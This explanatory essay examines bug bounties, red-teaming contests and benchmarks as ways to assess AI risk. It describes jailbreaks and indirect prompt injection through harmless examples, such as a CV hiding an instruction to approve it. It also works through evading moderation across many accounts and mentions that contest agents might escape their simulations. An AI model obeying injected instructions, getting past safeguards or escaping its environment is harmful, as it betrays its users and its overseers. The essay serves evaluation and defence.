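# Bug bounties and crowdsourced red teaming as ways to evaluate AI risk

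## What bounties, contests, red teams and benchmarks are

A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for each valid flaw they report under published rules. Software companies have run bounties since the 1990s. AI developers began using them in earnest in 2023, along with public contests in which hundreds of people try to make a model misbehave for prizes. People in the field call this crowdsourced red teaming. Developers use it because outsiders with spare time, unusual skills and a reason to try catch some flaws that staff miss. It is much less clear how well these findings show how dangerous an AI system is. That depends on who took part, what they were paid for, and what happened to the failed attempts.

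### How a software bounty works

*From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) divides the process into four stages: a researcher submits a report, reviewers check it, the company repairs the fault, and the company pays. For example, a web shop might have a fault that lets one customer open another customer's invoices. A researcher who notices it writes down the steps to reproduce it. The shop's reviewers repeat those steps and check that the invoice system is in scope, meaning on the published list of things the shop pays people to attack. Security staff call this stage triage. Many programmes also offer safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith within the rules.

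*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) describes the same process at Google, using the company's own records. Google publishes a table of maximum rewards by type of flaw and severity. Its reviewers then adjust each payment based on factors such as how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw and how good the report is. Engineers pass the real problems to product teams and merge those that stem from the same mistake. Most reports do not lead to a product bug.

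Only the first person to report a flaw gets paid, so the company's spending depends on what people find rather than how long they search, as *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024) points out. If ten people search the same login page for a month and find nothing, the company owes nothing. This saves the company money, but it also means the company usually doesn't know how much searching people did in a month without reports.

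To be valid, a bug report must usually describe a flaw that is reproducible and fixable, according to *Understanding the Heterogeneity of Contributors in Bug Bounty Programs* (2017). Both requirements are hard to apply to AI.

### Attacks on AI systems, with harmless examples

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop people misusing a model. For example, the developer of a homework helper chatbot might want it to explain essays to pupils but never write them. The developer could train the chatbot to decline requests for finished essays. The developer could also add a classifier, a smaller AI system that reads each reply and blocks any that looks like a complete essay.

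A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. For example, a pupil might word a request so that a model meant to refuse to write essays writes one anyway. A universal jailbreak works across a whole range of forbidden requests, as it would if the same wording also produced lab reports, translations and maths homework. How wide the range must be is a matter of choice. Under the rules in Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, a jailbreak counts as universal once it gets the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions.

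In an indirect prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in content that an AI agent (a model that reads files, browses or sends messages on someone's behalf) will come across. Those instructions turn the agent against its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a mild example. A recruiter uses a language model to score CVs, and one applicant's CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve it for interview. The applicant never touches the recruiter's system. The recruiter, who is the user here, loses out, whereas the pupil who used the jailbreak got what they wanted.

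### Why AI models fit the scheme badly

Language models usually choose each next word partly at random, so the same prompt can succeed on one try and fail on the next. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four small open models on 876 harmful requests, twenty times each, under different randomness settings. Another model graded every answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. For 18 to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, the grade changed at least once. Some of this variation was noise in the grading, and the percentages may not apply to the leading commercial models, which are far larger. The variation matters for bounties because an attack that works one time in twenty will probably fail when a reviewer replays it once, yet a person who tries it twenty times has about a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰, if the tries are independent).

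OpenAI (2026) deals with this in its public safety bounty by requiring prompt injections that hijack a user's agent to work at least 50% of the time. This keeps triage manageable, but it also excludes an attack that works 40% of the time, which would be good enough for someone who can send the same malicious email to a thousand people.

It can also be unclear what a model was supposed to do, whereas everyone agrees that a customer should not see a stranger's invoices. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, read the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors, 36% of which had no reporting channel. All nine mentions of unauthorised data access put it in scope. Vendors were split on harmful output, with ten mentions in scope and twelve out, and most mentions of jailbreaking excluded it, with three in and eight out. Seven vendors explained exclusions by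 saying that the supposed flaw was expected behaviour.

A bounty on OLMo, an open language model, took place at the hacker conference DEF CON. The organisers judged reports against the model card, the document in which a developer states what a model is for. According to *To Err is AI* (2024), a policy researcher showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong. The card could be read as allowing legal advice, and the team responded by changing it to rule this use out. The report succeeded in a sense, but the problem it exposed was a gap in the specification.

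The last difficulty, and perhaps the most serious, is repair, because a developer can block the prompt in a bounty report without fixing the underlying weakness. David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers solved that problem by keeping commands and data strictly apart. A language model has no such separation, since it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never go away completely, and warns against filters that look for known bad phrases, because an attacker can always rephrase.

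Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, accept that many AI flaws have no known fix but argue that the same is true elsewhere in computing. Spectre, a family of flaws in modern processors, has no general fix either, and the industry manages it by blocking known attacks and adding layers of defence that make attacks harder. They suggest treating an unpatchable AI weakness as a class and each working attack as an instance of it. That seems right. Paying bounties for instances then makes sense if the developer learns something about the class from each one, but is worth little if the reports only add to a list of blocked phrases.

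### A short history

Netscape offered rewards for flaws in a test version of its web browser in 1995. By the late 2010s, bounties were common at large technology companies, and the US government had begun using them too. AI first appeared in bounty policies as an exclusion. The earliest AI-related change that Piao and colleagues found dates from December 2018, when Tripadvisor ruled its AI product out of scope. Twitter's 2021 bounty for finding bias in one of its algorithms was an early exception.

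OpenAI opened its first bug bounty on 11 April 2023 (OpenAI, 2023). It covered ordinary security flaws in the company's services but excluded the content of prompts and replies from launch day, as TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd* confirms. OpenAI explained in the programme's rules that safety issues in models are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Jailbreaks were the first example on its list of issues it would not pay for.

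Anthropic took the other side of that argument. It was already running an invitation-only bounty for safety issues in its released models, and in 2024 it added one for universal jailbreaks in high-risk areas such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Testers looked for weaknesses in a safeguard system that Anthropic had not yet released. Asking for universal jailbreaks partly answers OpenAI's objection, because a method that opens up many forbidden topics at once is much closer to a discrete, important bug than a single rude reply is.

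In March 2026, OpenAI launched the public safety bounty mentioned above, which pays for reports of hijacked agents, leaks of proprietary information and ways around account restrictions, even where no conventional security flaw is involved. The bounty excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI handles in private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks, that researchers must apply to join. OpenAI has also raised its top payout, as Pogorelec reported in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly relied on paying selected people to look for the attacks that matter most for catastrophic misuse.

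### Four ways of testing

A red-teaming contest is a time-limited event in which many people attack AI systems for prizes. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analyses a typical contest, which ran for ten days in September 2025, drew 504 registrations and set eleven challenges, such as getting a chatbot to misjudge the priority of a support ticket. Some contests offer much larger prizes. The security company Gray Swan relaunched its contest in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, 2026).

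An expert red team is a small, selected group that attacks a system according to a plan, often with deeper access than the public has. The practice comes from computer security, where Sinha and colleagues describe a red team as imitating a realistic adversary under agreed rules of engagement.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed scoring rule, run the same way on every model. Larsen's 876 requests came from two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench.

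| Method | Who tests | Who chooses the attacks | What is paid for | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug bounty | Anyone who accepts the rules, or an invited group | Each tester, within the published scope | Each valid flaw, usually to the first reporter only | A list of confirmed flaws, with little record of failed attempts |
| Red-teaming contest | Many people at once, for days or weeks | Each tester, against targets and goals the organiser sets | Prizes for meeting the winning condition or for rank | Successful attacks, and often a log of attempts |
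| Expert red team | A small selected group | The team, following a plan | The team's time, whatever it finds | A report on weaknesses and how the team reached them |
| Benchmark | Whoever runs the test set | The benchmark's designers, in advance | Nothing per flaw; the costs are building and running it | A score that can be compared across models |

These categories overlap in practice. An invitation-only bounty with early access to an unreleased system resembles an expert red team, except that the developer pays by result. Benchmarks differ most from the other methods because their items are fixed, whereas a person who meets a refusal tries something different. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how outsiders report AI flaws, notes that benchmarks allow standardised comparison but that many high-impact risks are found through red teaming and the study of deployed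 systems.

### A flaw is not yet a risk

Longpre and colleagues define a flaw, roughly, as conditions or behaviour that allow someone to violate a written or unwritten policy on an AI system's safety, security or undesirable effects. They define an incident as a real event that has already led to harm, loss or a violation. Calling something a flaw does not require estimating how likely anyone is to use it or what would happen if they did.

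Risk needs those further facts. Somebody must be able and willing to use the flaw, the use must do some harm, and it matters how often all this would happen. As a rough sum:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

In the earlier example of the CV with hidden text, if 200 applicants a year try the trick and it works one time in ten, 20 people get interviews they should not have had, and the interviewers reject most of them. If the same model, with the same flaw, made hiring decisions without human review, the harm would be many times greater. A bounty report on the model would be the same in both cases, because the tester measured at most the chance that an attempt succeeds. The number of attempts depends on who might try and what they want, and the harm depends on how the system is deployed. Nobody has good figures for either when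 the harms are rare and very large.

Some of this reasoning is already part of bounty rules. OpenAI's 2026 programme excludes jailbreaks that only yield information people can easily find with a search engine. These jailbreaks defeat the safeguard, but the attacker gains almost nothing. That gain is usually called uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the model than with the other tools available.

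### Three claims a test can support

The weakest claim is that a flaw exists. One success that a reviewer can confirm is enough to establish it, however many other people failed and however odd the successful prompt looked. Bounties are very good at producing claims of this kind, but the claims are narrow. In the OLMo bounty, one security engineer began by submitting single prompts that drew out harmful replies, and *To Err is AI* notes that these did not demonstrate any systematic failure.

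A stronger claim is that a given share of attempts, requests or attackers gets through. Calculating that share requires a total that includes failures. Bounty reports rarely give one. Contests often do, though the choice of total can greatly change the result. In the 2025 contest, 213 entrants solved the easiest challenge. That is 98% of the 217 whom Bozdemir and colleagues count as active, but they count only entrants who solved at least one challenge, which excludes anyone who tried and solved none. The share is 42% of all 504 who registered, which could be too low a figure because some of them may never have opened a challenge.

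Developers and regulators would most like to claim that no flaw of a given kind can be found with a given amount of effort. The claim has to specify the effort because nobody can search every possible prompt. "We found nothing" is informative only alongside how many people looked, how skilled they were, how long they searched and what they stood to win. In the same contest, 170 of the active entrants started the final challenge and 74 solved it. If the organisers had invited only the other 96, they would have recorded a null result, a test in which nobody met the winning condition, even though the flaw existed.

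## Setting the question, the winning condition and the reward

A paid test starts from a worry that is too vague for an outside tester to know what to attack, or for a judge to know when the tester has succeeded. The developer of the homework chatbot, for example, might worry that pupils will hand in essays the chatbot wrote. The organiser has to make the worry specific by deciding which version of the chatbot people may attack, which requests count, what a successful answer contains and what the tester must send in as proof. The developer might end up asking for one prompt that makes the chatbot write finished essays on five given titles, starting from an empty conversation. The stated result that a tester must produce to earn the reward is called the winning condition.

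Outsiders can understand this condition, and a judge can check an entry in a few minutes by pasting in the prompt. But the condition is narrower than the concern behind it, because a pupil who gets the chatbot to write one paragraph at a time can hand in the same essay without meeting the condition.

### OpenAI's biology bounty

OpenAI runs a bounty for jailbreaks that could help someone misuse biology, and it published four versions of the terms between July 2025 and July 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened in April, offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single jailbreak prompt that made GPT-5.5 answer five biosafety questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. Only the model in Codex Desktop, an OpenAI app, was in scope.

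Requiring a single prompt means the tester needs a general method rather than a separate trick for each of the five questions, and a general method might also work on dangerous questions outside the set. Because the questions are fixed, every tester faces the same task. The clean chat stops testers from gradually weakening the model's refusals over a long conversation, and lets a judge repeat the attack in a new window. The moderation clause presumably means that an attack must avoid the automated checks around the model as well as overcome the model's training to refuse.

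The terms of OpenAI's bio bounties have changed several times. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), the first round, had ten questions and no moderation clause. It offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak and $10,000 to the first team that answered all ten questions using several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) added the moderation clause two months later. By April 2026 OpenAI had cut the questions from ten to five and dropped the $10,000 prize. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into a standing private programme, starting with GPT-5.6, and raised the reward from $25,000 to $50,000.

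Requiring five answers instead of ten makes winning easier. If a prompt has an independent 80% chance of working on each question, it clears ten questions 11% of the time and five questions 33% of the time. The moderation clause makes winning harder, by an amount nobody outside OpenAI can estimate. So if nobody won in 2025 and someone won in 2026, that would not show that the safeguards had got worse.

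### Dangerous help that would not win

Someone who gets three of the five answers has not met the condition, though three might be enough for a person with some training. OpenAI may give smaller awards for partial wins, but they are discretionary and the amounts aren't published, so a tester deciding whether to spend a month on the problem can't count on getting one.

An attacker could also get the same five answers by using a different jailbreak for each question. OpenAI has a reason to care more about a universal jailbreak, since one person can find it and thousands of unskilled people can copy it. But a patient attacker doesn't need one, and since April 2026 the terms have not included a set prize for showing that separate jailbreaks work.

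Attackers can also spread their questions over many accounts. Suppose the automated checks catch each question 30% of the time, independently. A tester who has to get all five past them in a single attempt succeeds about 17% of the time. An attacker with enough spare accounts can repeat each caught question from a new one, and will have all five answers after about seven questions on average. OpenAI pays for ways around account bans under its public safety bounty, but that bounty excludes jailbreaks. Neither programme has a stated prize for showing that a jailbreak and a way around bans work together.

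The winning condition can also overstate the risk. If the five answers are in any good textbook, or would not be enough for a beginner to do the laboratory work, a winner has beaten the safeguard without showing much uplift. Outsiders cannot judge whether this is the case, because OpenAI keeps the questions secret.

### What other programmes pay for

The most similar scheme is Anthropic's standing *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. Under its terms as of about May 2026, the company pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that draws out detailed information on biological threats. Accepted testers receive a set of harmful questions and free access to a copy of the latest model with its live classifiers. Payment is on a sliding scale, with more for more detailed and accurate answers, which deals better with partial help from the model than an all-or-nothing prize does. However, the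 scale is internal, and Anthropic decides what counts as a substantial amount of harmful information at its "sole criteria and discretion". The company also uses the programme to test whether its monitoring detects attacks, so it can learn from testers who never earn a bounty.

OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty instead defines eligible flaws by their consequences. OpenAI accepts reports that a user's agent can be hijacked or that an agent performs forbidden actions on OpenAI's own website at scale. Reports of other harmful actions must show plausible and material harm. A flaw outside the listed categories may still earn money if it leads directly to user harm and OpenAI could take a discrete step to fix it, which brings back the old software requirement that a bug be fixable. The journalist Tom Quinn reported that the top payment was $7,500 at launch.

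The public bounty requires a hijack to work at least half the time, but the biology terms include no such rule. The difference makes some sense, because a person jailbreaking a model for their own use can keep trying until it works, while someone hijacking a stranger's agent may get only one chance with each victim.

Google has long declined to pay for jailbreaks. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives several reasons. A jailbreak usually affects only the attacker's own session, so its effect on other users is hard to assess. Duplicates are also hard to identify, which matters when only the first reporter gets paid. And there may be no limit to the number of jailbreaks people can find. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported that when Google opened a dedicated AI programme in October 2025, it kept jailbreaks out of scope,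 along with prompt injections and alignment issues (cases where a model's behaviour departs from what its developer intended). By then Google had paid more than $430,000 for flaws in its AI products.

The exclusion of prompt injection is narrower than it sounds. *Google launches dedicated AI bug bounty with rewards up to $30,000*, a summary by the aggregator Particle News, lists a hidden instruction that unlocks a smart lock through Google Home among the attacks that qualify. Google seems to be paying for the harmful result, regardless of the technique used to cause it.

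Microsoft had changed its AI bounty rules more often than any other vendor by August 2025, when Piao and colleagues finished collecting policies. Most changes concerned prices and the criteria for rewards. Microsoft also publishes a severity table specifically for AI flaws.

| Programme and date of terms | What earns a reward | What it leaves out | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI biology bounty, July 2026 | A universal jailbreak that defeats a set biosafety challenge | Narrow jailbreaks and partial answers, except at OpenAI's discretion | $50,000 |
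| Anthropic model safety bounty, about May 2026 | New universal jailbreaks that yield detailed answers on biological threats | Narrow jailbreaks and ordinary security flaws | $35,000 |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty, March 2026 | Hijacked agents, leaks of proprietary information, ways around account restrictions | Jailbreaks, and rule-breaking output with no demonstrable harm | $7,500 |
| Google AI programme, October 2025 | Attacks with real effects, such as rogue actions or stolen data | Jailbreaks and alignment issues | $20,000 before bonuses |

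### Is misuse a flaw at all?

Most AI companies have not written a winning condition for AI flaws. Piao and colleagues drew their 264 vendors from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm, and found that 40% ran a bounty and another 16% accepted reports without paying. Only 18% mentioned AI flaws anywhere in their policies. Forty-six vendors explained how to report AI flaws, 115 accepted reports but did not mention AI, and 103 refused reports of AI flaws or had no reporting channel at all. Vendors may still fix AI flaws that their policies don't mention. The developer of Cursor, a coding tool, had fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run code, although its policy did not mention AI flaws.

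Vendors that excluded particular AI flaws also gave reasons other than expected behaviour. Eight wanted a demonstrable impact, five said the results were hard to reproduce, four considered the risk low and two thought a patch was impossible. Hallucination, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact, fared worst, with one mention in scope and six out of scope.

Several of these reasons rest on a more general argument that developers often can't remove the potential for abuse without also removing a useful ability. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish security flaws, which need a fix, from abuse risks, which are "often inherent to product features". For example, a chatbot that is good at explaining how essays work will also help a pupil who plans to cheat. Piao and colleagues compare this with spell-checkers, whose makers nobody expects to block corrections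 in abusive letters.

The argument is right about general abilities. If a bounty paid for every bad use of a useful feature, it would never stop paying, and the developer would have nothing to repair. But the same Google rules also require protections that limit abuse at scale, and a protection can fail in a way that a judge can check. Once a developer has added a classifier and told the public that it blocks certain requests, a method for getting past it exposes a flaw in the classifier, even if the underlying ability is a feature. The biology bounties rely on this distinction between an ability and the protection around it.

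Most harms that reach the news are of a different kind. Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 recorded AI incidents involving the vendors in their sample. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. The incident database relies heavily on press coverage, so it probably overcounts harms that journalists can easily see. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors at least track such problems and share data with outside researchers, but they don't argue that vendors should pay for the reports.

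### How instructions steer testers

After settling the winning condition, organisers have to write instructions, which affect where testers look. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 past exercises and methods, 38 with human attackers and 190 automated. One organiser asked people to "make the AI behave badly", while others named a single risk area and divided it into subcategories. Some supplied worked examples of attacks, and some never explained what would count as harmful. Time limits ran from thirty minutes to two weeks. Two teams testing the same system for the same harm could have received almost entirely different instructions.

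The researchers then ran a simulation to see how much this matters. They took five instruction texts that Anthropic, Meta, Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and the Korean university KAIST had written for human testers. A language model rewrote each text to target physical harm, psychological harm or harm to people's autonomy, at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. For physical harm, the broadest version named only that category, the middle one named loss of life, and the narrowest added the making of one particular poison. An AI attacker wrote 100 attacks from each version and tried them on five open models, for 22,500 attacks in all, of which 20,812 gave usable results. Another model judged the replies.

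| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate (successful attacks divided by attacks tried) |
|---|---|
| Harm named broadly / more narrowly / very specifically | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long text | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With worked examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

Some differences are larger than the average. On GLM-5.2, the largest model the researchers tested, attacks aimed broadly at physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time, compared with only about 5% for the two narrower versions. Feffer and colleagues think that naming a severe harm triggers the model's refusals, while a broad request lets the attacker find a less well-guarded harm. If so, an organiser who asks about one notorious poison is testing the model where its developer has probably worked hardest, and can learn little about other physical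 harms from a good result.

Changing the named harm shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as changing the model under attack (1.31). But the instructions and the other factors in the statistical model together explained only about a tenth of the variation in which attacks worked. The figures for worked examples and definitions are the least reliable, because these features varied only between the five source texts, and some other difference between the texts could be responsible. The main patterns held when the researchers used a proprietary frontier model as the attacker and as the target.

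The simulated attacks used only AI attackers, which were told to follow the instructions carefully. A bored human contestant may skim them and go after whatever looks easiest. Still, the researchers' most practical point doesn't depend on the simulation. A test cannot show the absence of harms that nobody asked the testers to look for. The researchers want organisers to publish the instructions along with the success rate, or at least describe them where the exact wording would be dangerous.

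### What a higher reward brings in

The best evidence on reward size comes from ordinary software. In July 2024 Google raised the maximum reward for flaws in its most sensitive systems from $31,337 to $101,010, and kept the rate for its least sensitive tier the same. Wang and colleagues compared the eighteen months before the change with the six months from July, using 957 confirmed flaws reported by 487 researchers. They also checked whether reports were rising everywhere by examining two other Google programmes that had kept their posted rates.

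Their main measure is elasticity, the percentage change in flaws found per month divided by the percentage change in the average payment per flaw. Across all flaws, the monthly count rose from 35.4 to 48.3, or 37%, while the average payment rose by 177%:

elasticity = 37% ÷ 177% ≈ 0.21

At that rate, doubling payments brings in only about a fifth more flaws. But the response was much stronger for the most valuable reports. Reports that Google's reviewers marked as exceptionally good rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month, with an elasticity of 1.34. The estimated elasticity for flaws in the most sensitive systems was 7.2, though with a 95% confidence interval from 2.2 to 32. The other two programmes showed no significant increase in valuable flaws.

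The extra flaws came from a small group of unusually productive newcomers and from experienced researchers who turned to more valuable targets. The number of newcomers each month barely changed. Wang and colleagues suggest that most participants find a flaw by chance while using a product and will report it for any reasonable sum. Professionals, who live partly on bounties, go where the pay is best.

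This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in the same months could have affected the results, including a change in the number of flaws available to find. When the researchers left out flaws in Google's cloud products, the overall increase disappeared, but the increase in valuable flaws remained. The average payment also rose by 76% in the programmes with unchanged rates, which suggests that the average depends a good deal on which flaws people report. The direction of the effect on valuable flaws is therefore more believable than the exact elasticities.

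The Google result suggests that doubling the reward for OpenAI's biology bounty might attract a few very good attackers rather than many more applicants. Even that is uncertain, because Google's bounty was open to newcomers, whereas OpenAI selects its biology testers. Google could also draw on people who find software flaws for a living, but probably few people make a living from biology jailbreaks.

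### Can the reward measure how hard an attack is?

If better pay attracts better attackers, a large unclaimed reward can indicate how hard a system is to break. In the early 2000s, the computer scientist Stuart Schechter made a similar argument about software, proposing the market price of a new vulnerability as a measure of security. Suppose a company offers $50,000 for a working attack and nobody claims the money within a year. Anyone able to build the attack with $20,000 worth of effort has passed up a $30,000 profit, so the attack probably costs more than $50,000 to build. The company can keep raising the offer until somebody sells, and the final price is a rough estimate of the cost of breaking in. This estimate would be useful because prices are easier to compare across systems and years than lists of bugs.

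The trouble begins with the tester's uncertainty. Nobody knows beforehand whether an attack exists, whether a rival will find it first or whether the judge will accept it. A tester who cares only about money will take part when

chance of winning × reward > cost of the effort

With a 10% chance of winning, a $50,000 reward is worth $5,000 on average, or fifty hours of work at $100 an hour. If nobody claims it, one explanation is that no eligible person thought the problem worth much more than a week of their time. An attacker with a salary and a year to spend could work on it for much longer.

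People who find an attack can do other things with it than claim the reward. Wang and colleagues note that exploit brokers, who buy flaws to resell, tend to offer orders of magnitude more than bounties, though for a much narrower range of flaws. It is unclear whether a similar market exists for biology jailbreaks, but someone who wants to build a weapon won't sell a jailbreak to the developer at any price. Other people may hold on to an attack in case the reward goes up. Others would rather post a striking jailbreak online for the public credit, which winners give up because OpenAI and Anthropic both make testers sign confidentiality agreements. For all these reasons, an unclaimed reward is weaker evidence that a safeguard is strong.

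Many people distort the price in the opposite direction by accepting less than their time is worth, because they enjoy testing AI systems or are worried about the risks. If one of them wins $50,000, that doesn't mean a criminal could hire someone to do the same work for that sum.

Rewards also depend on what a company wants and can afford, so their size doesn't directly measure how hard a system is to break into. OpenAI pays base bounties of up to $100,000 for exceptional security flaws, twice its biology reward, but its servers are not necessarily twice as hard to break into as its biology safeguards. In November 2026, as Pogorelec reported, it raised the midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical security flaws more than fourfold on average, although its software had not become four times as secure.

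An unclaimed reward still gives a weak lower bound on how hard the task is for people like those who took part. The bound would be more informative if the organiser raised the reward while keeping the model and the winning condition fixed, and published how many people tried and for how long. OpenAI mostly did not keep the model fixed, since it introduced the higher biology reward together with a new model. The exception is GPT-5.5, which testers could attack for $25,000 from the spring and for $50,000 from 9 July. But OpenAI closed testing on that model on 27 July, and eighteen days at the higher reward is too short to learn much from.

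### The complaint about narrow rules

The company that writes the condition usually also judges the entries and pays the winner. It can therefore save money and avoid some embarrassment by writing the rules to exclude awkward findings. Piao and colleagues note that bounty hunters complained about disputes over severity and limited feedback well before AI programmes existed. The biology bounties give some grounds for similar complaints. OpenAI dropped the prize for using several prompts and limited the April 2026 round to one app, and both OpenAI and Anthropic leave themselves wide discretion over payment.

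The companies can fairly reply that broad rules bring in reports that no one can judge consistently, and that testers also suffer when they cannot tell what will earn money. Reviewers' time is also scarce, and Wang and colleagues describe how people using AI tools began flooding bounty programmes with worthless reports in 2025. OpenAI does not seem determined to avoid paying, since it halved the number of questions and later doubled the reward. A company known for cheating testers would also lose the professionals it most wants.

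This reply justifies narrow rules for deciding whom to pay. It does not justify a company telling the public that its model is safe from biological misuse because a narrow reward went unclaimed, since the people who could have shown otherwise may not have been eligible for a reward. One cheap improvement would be to publish a fixed reward for partial wins, such as the $10,000 that OpenAI offered in 2025 to teams that needed more than one prompt.

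## Choosing testers, their access and their legal terms

The organiser has to decide who may take part. Some tests are open to anyone who accepts the rules, some take applications, and some are by invitation only. Organisers usually choose testers more carefully when the subject is more dangerous. For example, Google lets almost anyone report flaws in its AI products, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic select the people who attack their biology safeguards.

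### Open entry or selection

Open entry brings in many people, including some whom recruiters would probably not have picked. Kahn reported that the top performer on the original version of the Arena, Gray Swan's contest platform, was a lawyer from Melbourne who happened to be good at tricking models.

Most entrants contribute much less. In the 2025 contest with eleven challenges, more than half of the people who registered solved nothing. Bozdemir and colleagues found that 72 of the 74 entrants who solved the hardest challenge had also solved all the others. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week contest on the Arena in which 464 people tried to hijack AI agents. One person wrote all 63 attacks in the largest group of near-identical successful attacks, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The results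 of an open contest therefore depend largely on whether a few unusually skilled people take part. Without them, even a contest with hundreds of entrants can be a weak test.

Selecting testers lets the organiser give each of them more attention. Anthropic made a 2025 bounty invitation-only so that its staff could give timely feedback, according to *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025). Selected testers can also see material that would be dangerous to publish, such as the questions in the biology bounties. An open contest on the same questions would show everyone what a weapon-maker needs to ask and pay strangers to collect the answers.

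Open contests avoid this problem by using harmless stand-ins. In one scenario of the hijacking contest, entrants had to make an email assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. This shows whether a hijack works without teaching anything dangerous. Stand-ins are probably less useful for biology, because developers guard dangerous subjects more heavily than harmless ones.

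The drawback of selection is that the developer chooses its own critics. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) reports a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI helped people get into its access programmes, while applicants without connections might never hear back. The evidence is informal conversations among the paper's authors and their colleagues, and the pattern may be partly because the companies had more applications than they could handle. Even fair selection by credentials would probably have excluded the lawyer from Melbourne.

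Selected testers may not put in much time, either. Some members of OpenAI's network of outside red teamers work as little as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

### How Gray Swan runs the Arena

On the public side of Gray Swan's Arena, anyone can attack models that have their safeguards switched on. The company also runs private arenas for AI developers, where vetted testers sign confidentiality agreements and sometimes attack models without safeguards. The public side offers beginners' challenges between the big contests, and Gray Swan invites top performers to join its professional testing work. It can therefore choose testers by demonstrated skill rather than by their CVs.

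Gray Swan relaunched the Arena in October 2026 with a contest on indirect prompt injection. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI funded the $300,000 in prizes, compared with $40,000 for the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe. Entrants attack agents inside simulated environments. Gray Swan's staff and outside testers check beforehand whether an agent can escape, and the company watches for escapes during the contest. The rules require a person to direct each agent, since a capable agent that nobody is watching might escape the simulation and attack a real system. Anyone who ignores a misbehaving agent is barred from that contest and future ones.

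Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do this work. When the Arena opened in September 2024, most targets were chatbots, and contestants only had to prompt them into producing something forbidden. Now contestants may have to plant hidden text on a website and set up an environment for an agent to work in. Fredrikson put the Arena's community at about 15,000 people and said it would be shrinking if Gray Swan had not worked hard to keep people engaged.

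He gave no figure for the number of able testers, and the 15,000 are members of a chat server, many of whom may never enter a contest. His company sells access to testers, so it benefits if customers think testers are scarce. The claim is still plausible because the work has become more technical. If he is right, a fall in successful attacks between 2024 and 2026 could partly reflect a shortage of good attackers rather than stronger models.

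### What each kind of access can reveal

Suppose a tester asks the public version of the homework chatbot for an essay and gets nothing useful. The tester usually cannot tell whether the model declined, the classifier blocked a finished essay, or the model is bad at essays. The difference matters to a developer deciding whether to release a more capable model, because a model that cannot help is safe even if someone breaks the safeguards.

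| What the tester can use | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | Can an ordinary user get past all the safeguards together? | Which safeguard stopped a failed attack, and what the model could do without it |
| Safeguards before release | Are there weaknesses the developer can repair before the public finds them? | Whether the final version has the same weaknesses |
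| The model without safeguards | How much harmful help could the model give if every safeguard failed? | How hard the safeguards are to beat |
| Internal logs and monitoring records | Did the developer notice the attack, and how quickly? | What happened in attacks that left no trace in the records |

Giving testers separate access to the model and the classifier can also save a great deal of effort. Suppose the model's trained refusals fail 10% of the time, and the classifier misses 5% of the harmful replies that result. If these failures are independent, one attempt in 200 gets past both, and a tester who makes 100 attempts on the public product has a 61% chance of never succeeding (0.995¹⁰⁰). With separate access, 100 attempts on the model would produce about ten harmful replies, and 100 harmful replies fed to the classifier would produce about five misses. The failures are probably not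 independent, since a prompt disguised well enough to get past the classifier may also confuse the model, so testers still need to attack the whole system.

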